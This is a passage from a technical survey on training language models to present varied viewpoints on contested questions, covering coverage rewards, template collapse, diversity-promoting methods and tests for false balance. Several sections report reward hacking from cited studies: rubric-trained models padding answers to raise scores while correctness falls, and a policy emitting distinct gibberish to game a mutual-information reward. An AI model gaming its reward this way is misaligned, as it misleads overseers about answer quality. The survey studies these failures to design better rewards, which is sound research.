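The appendix to the OP-GRPO paper reports one test relevant to templates. Fu and colleagues prompted the models on their topics in three styles: a friendly request, a request for arguments for and against, and a short instruction. Average accuracy hardly varied between styles, and they conclude that the model doesn't rely on fixed templates. But a policy that used the same layout for every request would pass this test easily. Nothing else in their evaluation compares answers to different questions.

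On open questions, a shared layout can be harmless if the content is specific. Encyclopedia articles and voter guides follow standard layouts, which help readers find things faster. A test therefore shouldn't fail a model just for having a house style. But a layout can also restrict content. If it has one paragraph for supporters and one for critics, there is no natural place for the view that the law should allow assisted dying but keep doctors out of it. On vaccines, the same layout leads the model to invent an opposing side. A coverage reward also doesn't guarantee that the content will be specific.

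### Evidence from checklist rewards

A list of viewpoints is a simple rubric, a checklist that a judge model uses to grade answers to one question. Researchers have trained models with rubrics in medicine and science, and some of the results look much like the predicted failure.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified 12,956 rubric items. Items that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check correctness or forbid something carried 8.6%. After training on medical questions, judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same panel who didn't see it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

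This happened with an accurate training judge. With a weaker one, a growing share of the new credit was undeserved. In medicine, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited items early in training and 65% later. About a fifth of the errors across all runs came from the judge checking only whether the answer was on the right topic. Entailment scoring of viewpoints can fail in the same way. Mahmoud and colleagues call the link between presence-based items and worse answers correlational, and they trained each configuration only once.

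*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to testing the cause. When researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics, its rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers traced this to adding up separate item scores, which lets a model make up for a missed decision with easy extras.

They could see the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how three versions of the reward changed. The first adds up the credit for each item. The second groups related items and gives credit only if every item in a group holds. The third also gives each group a failure clause, which is a condition that cancels the group's credit.

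| Edit to the answer | Items added up | Grouped | Grouped, with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Paraphrasing without changing the meaning shifted each reward by about one point, so only larger changes mean much. The ordinary reward gave a lot of credit for naming something and did not penalize a needless medical test. Such a test is analogous to an unwarranted view on vaccines.

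A designer could run the same check on a coverage reward in an afternoon by adding a false claim to the vaccine answer, replacing an argument about assisted dying with just its name, or deleting the least common view, and then seeing whether the score changes.

The damage didn't appear in every domain. In dialogue and writing, judges without a rubric preferred the trained models, and in science the two judges disagreed. A survey of views on assisted dying partly resembles both a medical answer and a piece of writing, so these results make the failure plausible but don't show how large it would be.

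### Template collapse

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied a more extreme form of sameness, which they call template collapse. They trained language models that wrote out their reasoning as they acted over several steps in tasks such as box-pushing puzzles, shopping websites and mathematics. In template collapse, the reasoning still varies when the model retries a problem, but it no longer depends on the problem.

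Information theory separates the two kinds of variety. If $X$ is the question and $T$ the template of the answer, then

$$H(T) = I(X;T) + H(T \mid X)$$

The entropy $H(T)$ measures how varied the templates are overall, and $H(T \mid X)$ measures how varied they remain once the question is known. The mutual information $I(X;T)$ measures how much knowing the template reduces uncertainty about the question. Eight equally likely templates have an entropy of $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits.

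| How the model chooses its template | $H(T)$ | $H(T \mid X)$ | $I(X;T)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same one every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of eight at random, whatever the question | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| One for each of eight equally common kinds of question | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The random model chooses from the same eight templates whether the question is about assisted dying or vaccines. Someone who tested it by repeatedly asking about assisted dying would find 3 bits of variety and might conclude that it had no stock answers. The model with one template for each kind of question would look rigid in the same test, even though it adapts to what the user asked.

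A partial collapse also lowers the mutual information. Suppose a model ignores the input with probability $\alpha$ and draws its answer from a common stock, but otherwise behaves as before. Wang and colleagues prove that the mutual information then falls to at most $1-\alpha$ times its earlier value. A model that switched to stock answers 40% of the time would keep at most 60% of its mutual information.

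#### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues estimate mutual information by trying to match each piece of reasoning to its problem. They compute the probability of the text given each problem in the batch and check whether its own problem gives the highest probability. With 64 problems, a fully collapsed model's reasoning would be matched correctly by chance 1.56% of the time.

In their training runs, this measure fell well before task performance did, while variety within each problem stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best version of the measure had a correlation of 0.39 with success, which is moderate but has the right sign, while entropy measures had correlations of −0.11 to −0.14. A format check can't replace this measure, because some runs produced almost perfectly formatted output with reasoning that had little to do with the problem.

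Their explanation is about signal and noise. Each update combines a push from the reward with a push from terms such as the KL penalty, which don't depend on how well an answer did. The reward's push on a problem satisfies

$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x) \rVert \le C\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid X=x)}$$

where $C$ depends on the policy and the variance is across answers to the same problem. If all the answers score about the same, the reward has little to say, and the other terms dominate. Wang and colleagues argue that those terms then wear away the differences between problems.

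To test this, they split the box-pushing problems into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate model on each. The estimated mutual information fell steadily from 0.95 in the highest-variance quarter to 0.73 in the lowest. Success fell from 21.1% to 11.0%, though the two lowest-variance runs were about equal. In the main configuration, keeping only high-variance problems raised average success on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. With GRPO, the average gain was 3.7 points, and success fell on one task.

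The evidence that reward variance matters is stronger than the evidence that the KL penalty erases differences. The reference model's answers depend on the question, so staying close to that model should preserve some of that dependence. In one set of runs in the appendix, KL regularisation kept the estimates of mutual information stable, as the filter did.

#### Applying this to viewpoints

Wang and colleagues studied reasoning in tasks with checkable outcomes, so it is an inference that the same thing happens to answers on contested questions. A coverage reward also differs because it uses a separate list for each question, which should favour answers that fit the question.

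The inference is most plausible late in training. OP-GRPO's coverage reward stops rising at 80%. Once most answers about nuclear power have passed that point, their rewards differ only by uniqueness and format, which are judged the same way on every question. A designer could check for this by recording how often all the answers in a group earn the same coverage reward.

### Fixed formats in the prompt

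A fixed format might narrow answers even without a reward for it. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts that contained only the instruction with prompts in the standard chat layout, which marks the user's and assistant's turns with special markers. It tested five models on nine tasks, including explaining things, finishing stories and inventing news. The chat layout gave less diverse output in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama 3 on one story task, diversity of meaning was 0.19 with the layout and 0.38 without it. In the news task, outputs with the chat layout also varied less in length and number of sentences.

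Replacing the markers with meaningless ones helped only a little, and even plain labels for the two speakers reduced diversity. Yun and colleagues suggest that models learn during fine-tuning to associate this structure with a certain way of responding. Kwon and Zou (2026) also report in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* that chat templates often reduce diversity. When they put a vague opening such as "Let's think step by step" into a chat template, models often just asked what the user wanted to think about.

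Both papers changed the format of the prompt rather than the answer, and neither dealt with contested questions, so they don't show that lines beginning "In the perspective of" make a model's arguments more alike. Their results are still a reason to test a model in the exact format its users will have, because a test with bare prompts could overstate its variety.

### Four tests for stock answers

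Coverage and accuracy scores can stay high while answers become more alike. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluations while the diversity of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Detecting this requires measuring the similarity of answers separately, before the coverage training and at intervals during it.

#### Match answers to questions

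The tester collects answers to, say, 64 contested questions, hides the words that give away the topic, and has a judge model guess which question each answer belongs to. The masking is essential because a stock answer with "assisted dying" pasted in is easy to match, even though its reasons would fit any subject. After masking, "supporters value personal freedom" could belong to almost any of the questions, but "doctors who object might still have to refer patients" could belong to only a few.

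One of Wang and colleagues' estimates also gives a result in bits if the tester uses base-2 logarithms:

$$\hat I = \text{average of } \log_2 \frac{p(z \mid x_{\text{own}})}{\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} p(z \mid x_j)}$$

Here $z$ is the answer, $x_{\text{own}}$ its question and $P$ the number of questions. The estimate is 0 if each answer is equally probable under every question, and it can't exceed $\log_2 P$, or 6 bits for 64 questions. The score of good human answers, masked in the same way, would be a realistic target. Wang and colleagues used this kind of matching on reasoning in puzzles and similar tasks, without masking topic words. The method would need validating on viewpoint answers.

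#### Compare outlines

A judge model can outline each answer as a sequence of moves, such as "calls the issue complex, gives supporters' reasons, gives critics' reasons, says it depends on values". The tester then checks how often answers to different questions share an outline. Kirk and colleagues previously measured diversity across inputs, but they compared wording and content rather than outlines. If answers to open questions often share an outline, that may be a house style, but if answers about vaccines share it too, the model has failed.

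Small samples can inflate the mutual information estimate. With four answers per question, the measured variety within a question can't exceed $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so the model that picks among eight templates at random would appear to have at least 1 bit of dependence on the question when it has none. To correct this, the tester can shuffle the answers among the questions, recalculate the mutual information, and subtract the result from the original estimate.

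#### Track length and the number of views

The easiest test is to measure how much the number of views and the length of answers vary between questions. This variation matters more than the average. Reasoning became shorter as templates took hold in Wang and colleagues' runs, but answers from models trained on rubrics became longer, so neither a rise nor a fall in average length is a reliable sign. A model is suspect if it gives about the same number of views, at about the same length, to every question. Fu and colleagues report average lengths for their models but not how much the length varies between questions.

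#### Swap reasons between questions

The tester takes a reason from one answer, changes the topic words, and asks a judge or a person whether it would make equal sense in the answer to another question. "It could affect vulnerable people" would fit answers about assisted dying, gambling, immigration or nuclear power, unlike "Some patients might ask to die because they can't get decent care at home". The share of reasons that fit most other questions directly measures stock content. Some general reasons are legitimate, since autonomy matters in many debates, so the result should again be compared with good human answers. Fu and colleagues didn't run this test or the two comparisons between answers.

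### Repairs, and whether anyone has tried them

**Penalising unwarranted views.** The simplest fix is to combine coverage with precision, for example by taking their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is coverage. The answer that surveys both sides on vaccines would then score 0.67 instead of 1. OP-GRPO doesn't do this. The combined reward suggested earlier would also need changing, because it penalises only positions that no real group holds, and some people do believe that vaccines cause autism. A good answer may describe that belief to correct it, so the penalty should apply only when an answer presents the claim as plausible.

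Failure clauses are the closest thing researchers have tried. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, combining them with grouped items raised the score on physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without reducing the rubric score. That was still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

The reward could count a view only if the answer states it, gives a reason specific to the question, and does both in a way the view's holders would accept. Grouping medical criteria like this, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the loss. Shortening the answers was not a substitute, since cutting them by 42% did not change the score on physicians' criteria. Nobody appears to have tried this grouping on viewpoints.

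Training could also include settled questions, which have only one viewpoint listed. The policy could then learn to answer these directly, provided the reward also penalizes inventing a second side. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Hoffmann and colleagues tried this.

Fu and colleagues tested their reward without the uniqueness term and with weaker matching, but not without the format bonus. Their matcher needs uniform lines, so a designer who dropped the bonus would probably need a judge model that can score the summary directly, which would take more compute.

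Three 2026 papers change the rubric before or during training. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the policy never optimises the same one twice. *MetaRubric* rewards support for an answer's content as well as coverage, and revises the criteria in response to the policy's errors. *RubricArmor* repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. Dropping items at random probably wouldn't discourage a template, because an answer that surveys supporters and critics would score well on any part of the rubric. Checking support is more promising for questions about nuclear power, where an answer may include false figures.

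**Filtering out questions with little reward variance** worked on most of Wang and colleagues' tasks, but they didn't try it on viewpoints. It would stop updates on questions where all the answers already score the same. It wouldn't help if the remaining differences in reward came from format.

*UpSkill* (2026) pursued a related goal, using mutual information as a reward to make one model produce distinct kinds of response. Some runs collapsed because the model maximised the reward by producing distinct kinds of gibberish. A KL penalty made this less common. A policy rewarded for answers that identify their questions could likewise use a different odd phrase for each question. It is safer to measure mutual information without training the policy on it.

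The reward could subtract a small amount for each reason that passes the swap test, since such a reason would fit anywhere. The penalty would still affect training after GRPO subtracts the mean reward, because answers to the same question would contain different numbers of these reasons. This is untried, and a policy could avoid the penalty by adding invented statistics to make its reasons specific, so the reward would also need an accuracy check.

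## Rewarding variety across answers

A developer can also train for variety between answers. If asked repeatedly whether assisted dying should be legal, the model would argue for it in some answers and against it in others, with room in each to make the case properly. Researchers have tried to get this variety by changing the reward, the KL penalty or the pairs of answers used in preference training. Most of their tests used stories, puzzles or molecules.

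### Raising the reward of rare answers

Ordinary training keeps the reference model's odds between two equally good answers, so a rare one stays rare. GX-Chen and colleagues correct this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which gives a rare answer exactly enough extra reward to catch up. For each batch of sampled answers:

1. Set a threshold for a good answer.
2. Among the answers that reach it, find the one with the highest probability under the reference model. This is the anchor, $z$.
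3. Leave the rewards below the threshold unchanged, and replace the reward of every good answer $y$ with

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reference model gives the first a probability of 0.15 and the second a probability of 0.01. With β at 0.1, the rarer answer gains 0.1 × ln 15, or about 0.27, in reward. Under the optimal-policy formula, this multiplies its probability relative to the first answer by 15, so the two become equally likely.

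Every answer above the threshold ends up equally likely, no matter how high it scored, so the threshold has to exclude anything the model shouldn't say. If a fluent but false answer about vaccines reached the threshold, MARA would make it as common as the true one.

Ordinary training nearly always collapsed to one answer when the task was to produce a random 1 or 2, but many MARA runs learned a nearly even split. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on chat prompts. On a creative test set, a separate reward model gave the original model's answers 1.17, GRPO's 1.32 and the better MARA version's 1.60. The number of functionally distinct answers rose from 4.0 to 4.6, but a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, the same as with GRPO. In drug design, MARA found about 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules than the standard method.

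*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a different change, called inverse probability scaling. It sorts answers into outcomes, such as the different solutions to a puzzle, and divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group:

$$\tilde r(o) = \frac{r(o)}{\max(\hat p(o),\, \epsilon)}$$

Here $\hat p(o)$ is the share of the group with outcome $o$, and ε stops very rare outcomes from getting enormous rewards.

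If the outcomes were positions on assisted dying, a group of eight answers might contain six in favour and two against, all with a reward of 1. The scaled rewards are about 1.33 for the answers in favour and 4 for those against. GRPO turns these into advantages of about −0.6 and +1.7, so the update favours the minority view. Once the group is split four to four, all the scaled rewards are equal and the update no longer favours either view.

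Without a KL penalty, the frequency of each answer settles in proportion to its reward. Rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 lead to a 60/40 split, whereas ordinary training would make the first answer nearly certain. On settled questions, false answers must therefore get a reward of zero. If the true answer about vaccines earned 0.9 and the false one 0.1, the policy would give the false answer 10% of the time.

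The method did well on puzzles with a known set of valid solutions. Samples from a model trained with GRPO recovered 16%, 32% and 10% of the solutions in three domains, while inverse probability scaling raised this to 44%, 90% and 61%. In the first domain, the share recovered with scaling ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the group size and ε, without a clear pattern. The gains on molecules are harder to interpret. On one task, the standard method found only one high-scoring molecule, but GX-Chen and colleagues report that the same method found more than 5,400 on a task of the same name, so the set-ups must have been very different.

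Neither paper tested its method on viewpoints, and neither method can reinforce a view that the policy never samples.

### Splitting the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues leave the reward alone and change the penalty. Their soft preference learning gives separate weights to its two parts, variety and closeness to the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

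Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy's answers, and the cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is large when the policy gives answers that the reference model finds improbable. Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers an answer to the single alternative, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\; p^{1/\alpha}$$

With β at 0.1 and an even-handed reference model, ordinary RLHF turns a 60/40 preference on assisted dying into a 98/2 split. Raising α to 0.2 gives about 88/12, and raising it to 1 restores 60/40. A larger α also reduces the effect of the reference model's own skew. If that model gives a common view 20 times as often as an equally good rare one, an α of 0.2 reduces that ratio to about 4.5.

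However, one value of α applies to every question, so raising it, like raising β, also makes false answers about vaccines more common. In the earlier vaccine example, an α of 0.2 produces the false answer about once in 5,800 times, far more often than ordinary RLHF does. Slocum and colleagues recommend a value between β and 1 because quality falls when α is large.

The experiments compared soft preference learning, implemented as a variant of DPO, with ordinary DPO at raised sampling temperatures. In chat, soft preference learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity on all nine combinations of a quality measure and a diversity measure. In mathematics, the benefit depended on the number of attempts. With 128 attempts at each hard grade-school problem, the model trained with soft preference learning solved 58% of the problems, compared with 49% for ordinary DPO. With one attempt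 at each easy problem, it solved 24%, compared with 34% for ordinary DPO, so a user who reads only one answer would be worse off.

This is the only one of these methods tested on political opinions. Each model wrote 32 answers to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online quiz, and GPT-4o mini rated the answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". With α at twice β, the ratings varied more than with ordinary DPO and about as much as with DPO at a temperature of 1.4.

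The result is encouraging, but a wider spread of ratings doesn't necessarily mean a wider range of coherent views. One of the published high-temperature answers degenerates into fragments of code and text in several languages, and the judge still rated it "strongly agree". The answers from soft preference learning are much more readable, but one supports its case with a quotation attributed to Frantz Fanon that appears to be invented. Slocum and colleagues also didn't compare the spread of ratings with how people divide on the statements.

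### Choosing different pairs to compare

DPO normally trains on the best and worst of several sampled answers. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, pick the pair differently:

1. Sample a set of answers and score their quality.
2. Put the answers with scores near the top of the range in a "good" pool and those near the bottom in a "poor" pool.
3. Train the model to prefer the rarest answer in the good pool to the most common one in the poor pool.

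A setting called ρ determines how much of the score range counts as near the top or bottom. The researchers judged an answer's rarity by the model's probability for it, the frequency of its words, or another language model's assessment.

On assisted dying, the chosen answer might be a good essay on why doctors should stay out of the process, and the rejected one a bland survey of views that the model writes constantly. The method could therefore discourage stock answers as well as add variety. But if annotators' tastes shape the quality score, minority views may rarely score high enough to be considered.

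Lanchantin and colleagues tested the new method on inventing people and stories. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B for random people, it named more than a tenth of them Astrid. On average, 24% of the names, cities and jobs in its valid outputs were unique. Online DPO, which keeps sampling new answers during training, cut this to 9%, while the online version of the new method raised it to 54%. When the task was to list five words for a story, the new method with ρ at 30% produced 75% more variety than DPO but scored 6% lower on quality.

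Measuring rarity by probability added the most new words to the stories. It raised the number of distinct words by 35% over the original model, compared with 2% for the language model's assessment of rarity. That assessment may be the better measure for viewpoints, because an essay can have a low probability just because its wording is unusual.

### Multiplying quality by difference

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Darling, a method that rewards diversity directly. A trained classifier identifies which answers to a prompt mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, and its reward is its quality multiplied by its diversity.

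In the earlier group of six answers in favour of assisted dying and two against, each answer in favour differs from two of the other seven, so its diversity is 0.29. Each answer against differs from six of the seven and scores 0.86. If all eight are equally good, each answer against gets three times the reward of each answer in favour. A nonsensical answer gets little benefit from being different, because the reward multiplies its diversity by its low quality.

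Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 chat prompts using either GRPO or Darling. On AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, GRPO raised the model's win rate from 32% to 49%, and Darling raised it to 55%. On a separate novelty test, the average number of answers with distinct meanings fell from 5.3 to 2.1 with GRPO but rose slightly to 5.5 with Darling. Models trained with Darling also solved more competition mathematics problems than those trained with GRPO, whether they had one attempt or 128.

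Darling leaves out GRPO's division by the spread of scores, which made a large difference. When Li and colleagues put the division back, the number of distinct answers was only 3.4.

### Varied texts and varied viewpoints

These methods disagree about what counts as a different answer:

| Method | What it changes | What counts as different | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARA | Reward | The whole text | A random number, creative chat, molecules |
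| Inverse probability scaling | Reward | Outcomes the designer defines | A grid, puzzles, molecules |
| Soft preference learning | KL penalty | The whole text | Chat, mathematics, factual quizzes, political statements |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | Training pairs | An improbable text, rare words or a model's opinion | Invented people, stories |
| Darling | Reward | A different meaning, according to a classifier | Chat, creative writing, mathematics |

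Making texts equally likely gives a larger share of the answers to views that people can express in more ways. Suppose 1,000 essays on assisted dying reach MARA's threshold, 900 in favour and 100 against. If MARA works perfectly, each essay has the same probability, so 90% of the answers are in favour.

The entropy bonus in soft preference learning has a similar weakness. A policy that chooses among 1,000 equally likely wordings of one argument has about 10 bits of entropy. Splitting its answers evenly between two opposing sides, with 1,000 wordings each, adds only one bit. The policy can therefore get most of the bonus by paraphrasing a single argument.

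Li and colleagues found that answers can stay varied in wording while losing variety in meaning. After GRPO, the score for distinct four-word sequences was 92.8%, almost the same as the original model's 93.9%, even though the number of distinct meanings had fallen by more than half. When they rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of different meanings, the wording became about as varied as with Darling, but the number of distinct meanings was only 3.6. In mathematics, the policy often earned this reward by switching language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

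Even a classifier that compares answers by meaning may not separate viewpoints. In one published example, a user asks for one place to buy a leather wallet. Two of Darling's four answers recommend the same brand for different reasons, and Li and colleagues count this as useful variety. By that standard, eight answers in favour of assisted dying could all count as different if each gave its own reason.

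A designer who wants varied viewpoints therefore has to define the categories explicitly. Inverse probability scaling makes this easy, because the outcomes can be positions on the question. If every text is its own outcome, the method has no effect, because each of eight answers has a frequency of one eighth, all the rewards grow eightfold, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the change. MARA could also use the reference model's total probability for each view instead of the text's probability, but GX-Chen and colleagues didn't test this version.

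### Matching a chosen mix of views

An even split isn't always the right goal either, since a position held by 5% of people need not appear in half the answers. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) point out that entropy bonuses and higher temperatures can only push towards an even spread. They instead propose training the policy to match a specified distribution over some category of output. Dierking and colleagues' stance-distribution matching applies a similar idea to viewpoints.

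The designer chooses a target $q(v)$, which is how often each view $v$ should appear. If $p(v)$ is how often the policy expresses that view, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first two terms are the ordinary RLHF objective, and γ is the weight on missing the target. (Dierking and colleagues write both weights as their inverses.) The optimal policy follows in four steps:

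1. Moving away from the RLHF optimum costs β times the KL divergence from that optimum.
2. This divergence has two parts. One comes from changing how often each view appears, and the other from changing which answers represent each view.
3. The target concerns only how often views appear, so the policy has no reason to change the mix of answers within a view. The second part is zero at the optimum.
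4. The remaining problem is to minimise $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|p_{\text{RLHF}}) + \gamma D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|q)$.

The solution is a geometric mix of the RLHF frequencies and the target:

$$p^*(v) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(v)^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}\; q(v)^{\gamma/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

Suppose RLHF would produce a 98/2 split on assisted dying, the target is 60/40, and the two penalties are equal. Each distribution then gets half the weight. The resulting odds are √(49 × 1.5), or about 8.6 to 1, which is roughly a 90/10 split. This is still far from the target because a geometric mix stays close to an extreme split. Making γ three times β gives about 78/22, and making it nine times β gives about 68/32.

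The target also keeps minority views from disappearing when β becomes very small, as they do under ordinary RLHF. With γ fixed, the odds between two views approach the target odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\gamma}$, where Δ is the difference between the highest reward available for each view. If γ is 1 and both the target and the annotators' preferences favor the majority's answer 60 to 40, the split settles at about 69/31.

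Under stance-distribution matching, replacing one essay with ten equally good rewordings doesn't change how often its view appears, as long as their combined probability under the reference model equals the original essay's. But the method also keeps whatever mix of answers RLHF produced within each view. If the model always gives the same stock case against assisted dying after RLHF, stance-distribution matching will only make that case appear more often.

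#### Pooling across questions

Measuring how often a policy expresses each view on one question takes many samples. Dierking and colleagues therefore combine questions that involve the same underlying value. One judge model decides whether a question is relevant to that value, and a second rates each answer from 1 to 7 between its two poles. The program keeps a running tally that covers roughly the last 256 ratings and adds a bonus to each answer's reward:

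$$\gamma\left[\ln q(s) - \ln \hat p(s)\right]$$

where $s$ is the answer's rating and $\hat p(s)$ is the share of recent answers with that rating. To illustrate with just two positions, if the target is 60/40, recent answers are split 90/10 and γ is 1, an answer on the overrepresented side loses 0.41 and one on the other side gains 1.39.

Pooling creates a loophole, which Dierking and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose ten questions set personal freedom against protecting vulnerable people, and the target is a 60/40 split in favour of freedom. A policy that always favours freedom on six questions and protection on the other four meets the target exactly. If assisted dying is one of the six, nobody who asks about it will get the case for protection.

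The update may also fail to restore variety when the answers to a question have already become alike. If all eight answers about assisted dying get the same rating, they get the same bonus, which cancels out within the group.

Dierking and colleagues reply that it is more natural to target a value across many questions than to target repeated answers to one question. This is reasonable for everyday choices, such as how strictly to plan a trip. But for a major public controversy, setting a target for each question seems worth the extra samples.

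#### A preliminary test

The test consisted of two training runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using everyday dilemmas rather than political controversies. In each run, a reward model pushed the Llama model towards one side of one cultural value, while stance-distribution matching was meant to keep a chosen mix of answers on a second value.

The reward still worked. The policy's probability of taking the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97% in the first run and from 82% to 91% in the second. On the other value, the KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in the first run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the second. The answers moved towards the target but didn't reach it, and they ended further from it in the second run, where many questions involved both values and the reward worked against the target.

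Much of the second run's improvement came from a drop in neutral answers from 24% to 14%. Both targets gave the neutral rating no weight, so this reward would penalise balanced surveys. A developer who wants such surveys would have to choose a different target.

The same judge model scored the answers during training and evaluation, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge. Dierking and colleagues report no matching runs without the target, and they didn't test whether the trained model can still take an opposing view on request. They describe the evaluation as preliminary, and the theory doesn't cover the pooled version they trained.

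### The lottery objection

Most people ask a question once and read one answer. Even if stance-distribution matching worked perfectly, a 60/40 target would mean that six in ten users who asked about assisted dying got the case for it and four in ten got the case against. Chance would decide which case a user saw, and the answer might not reveal that another user had been told the opposite.

Pooled targets partly address this problem, because someone who asks many questions over a year would see arguments from both sides of a value even if each answer took only one. But that person may ask about assisted dying only once, perhaps while a parent is dying, and a later answer about nuclear power with a different slant would not make up for a one-sided answer to that question.

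Another reply is that users can ask for the other side. This only works if the model remains steerable, and one-sided training can make it less so. Users also have to know what to ask for. Most people know that assisted dying has opponents, but fewer would think to ask for the case for legalising it without involving doctors. An answer that argues for one view could at least name the main alternatives in a closing sentence.

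The best response is to sample several answers and then show them together or summarise them in one reply. How well this works depends on how varied the samples are. If answers split 60/40 between two viewpoints, three random samples include both 72% of the time. With a 90/10 split this falls to 27%, and with a 98/2 split to 6%. Sorting a larger set of answers by viewpoint and picking a good one from each group is more reliable.

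Variety across answers then becomes a way to cover more views within a single reply. It can also help during training. If the policy's chance of mentioning a rare view rises from 2% to 20%, the chance that the view appears in a group of 16 sampled answers rises from 28% to 97%, so a coverage reward will usually have an example to reinforce.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who described typicality bias, also proposed verbalized sampling, which gets several candidates by changing the prompt, without any training. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five and the probability of each. They argue that a collapsed model answers an ordinary request with its most typical joke, but that its most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied list. In creative writing, they found 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as with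 direct prompting, and more capable models benefited more.

For assisted dying, a developer could ask the model for five positions, the best reason for each, and the share of people who hold it. The application could show all five, so that what a user reads doesn't depend on chance, or pick one at random to simulate a population. This works with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain, and the developer can change the prompt in minutes if it fails. The training methods, by contrast, need thousands of sampled answers and a reliable way to classify them.

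However, a model can list plausible positions with made-up probabilities, so developers who intend to show the probabilities should check them against real surveys. The prompt also can't restore a view that the model has lost. And it suits only open questions, because asking for five different answers to whether vaccines cause autism encourages false ones.

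## Checking a trained model for false balance and political slant

A developer who has trained a model to cover several views, or to vary them, should check it for two more faults before release. The model may present rival views on a settled question about vaccines as readily as on an open one about assisted dying, and it may serve one political side better than the other. A sensible order is to test it first on a mix of settled and open questions, since a judge model can score the answers cheaply, then compare its answers to requests from opposed political sides, and use paid human raters last.

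### Mixing settled questions with open ones

A simple score for a mix of settled and open questions is the difference

$$G = P(\text{survey} \mid \text{open}) - P(\text{survey} \mid \text{settled})$$

where "survey" means presenting rival answers as live options. A model that surveys every question scores 0, and so does one that always picks a side. Plain accuracy could hide the first failure. If 90% of the test questions are open, a model that surveys everything gets 90% of them right.

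*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that allows a rough version of this calculation. The test treated 48 questions about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as settled and 3,000 prompts about political opinions as open. GPT-4o surveyed views on 99.3% of the opinion prompts and answered 64.6% of the rights questions directly, so its $G$ was at least 0.64. Claude 3.5 Sonnet surveyed views on 68.8% of the rights questions and avoided another 16.7%, so its $G$ would be at most 0.31, even if it surveyed views on every opinion prompt.

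Both models are now well out of date. With 48 questions, the margin of error on GPT-4o's 64.6% is about 14 points either way. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, including its own, and a human check of a small sample found 75% agreement with its labels.

The labels used to grade answers can miss false balance. Fisher and colleagues count a survey of views as a good answer when a user asks about a conspiracy theory in good faith, and GPT-4o gave one 82.4% of the time. Some of these prompts ask for arguments for and against, so describing both is reasonable. But the same label covers answers that explain why the theory fails and answers that leave the matter open, and only the second kind is false balance.

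*Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025), which also covers human rights questions, has a grading scheme that makes this distinction and would suit the vaccine question. The judge model classifies whether an answer gives an opposing perspective equal weight, plays it down or only hints at it. All three count as hedging, but strongly refuting it does not.

A simpler method is to count hedging words. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses a program that flags answers with no hedges to find disputed claims that a model states as fact, for example about seed oils or the causes of a historical collapse. This is a reasonable check for overconfidence on open questions, but it could easily miss false balance. The program may find no hedge in the falsely balanced sentence "Supporters say vaccines cause autism and critics say they don't", but it would find one in the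 accurate sentence "vaccines may cause a sore arm".

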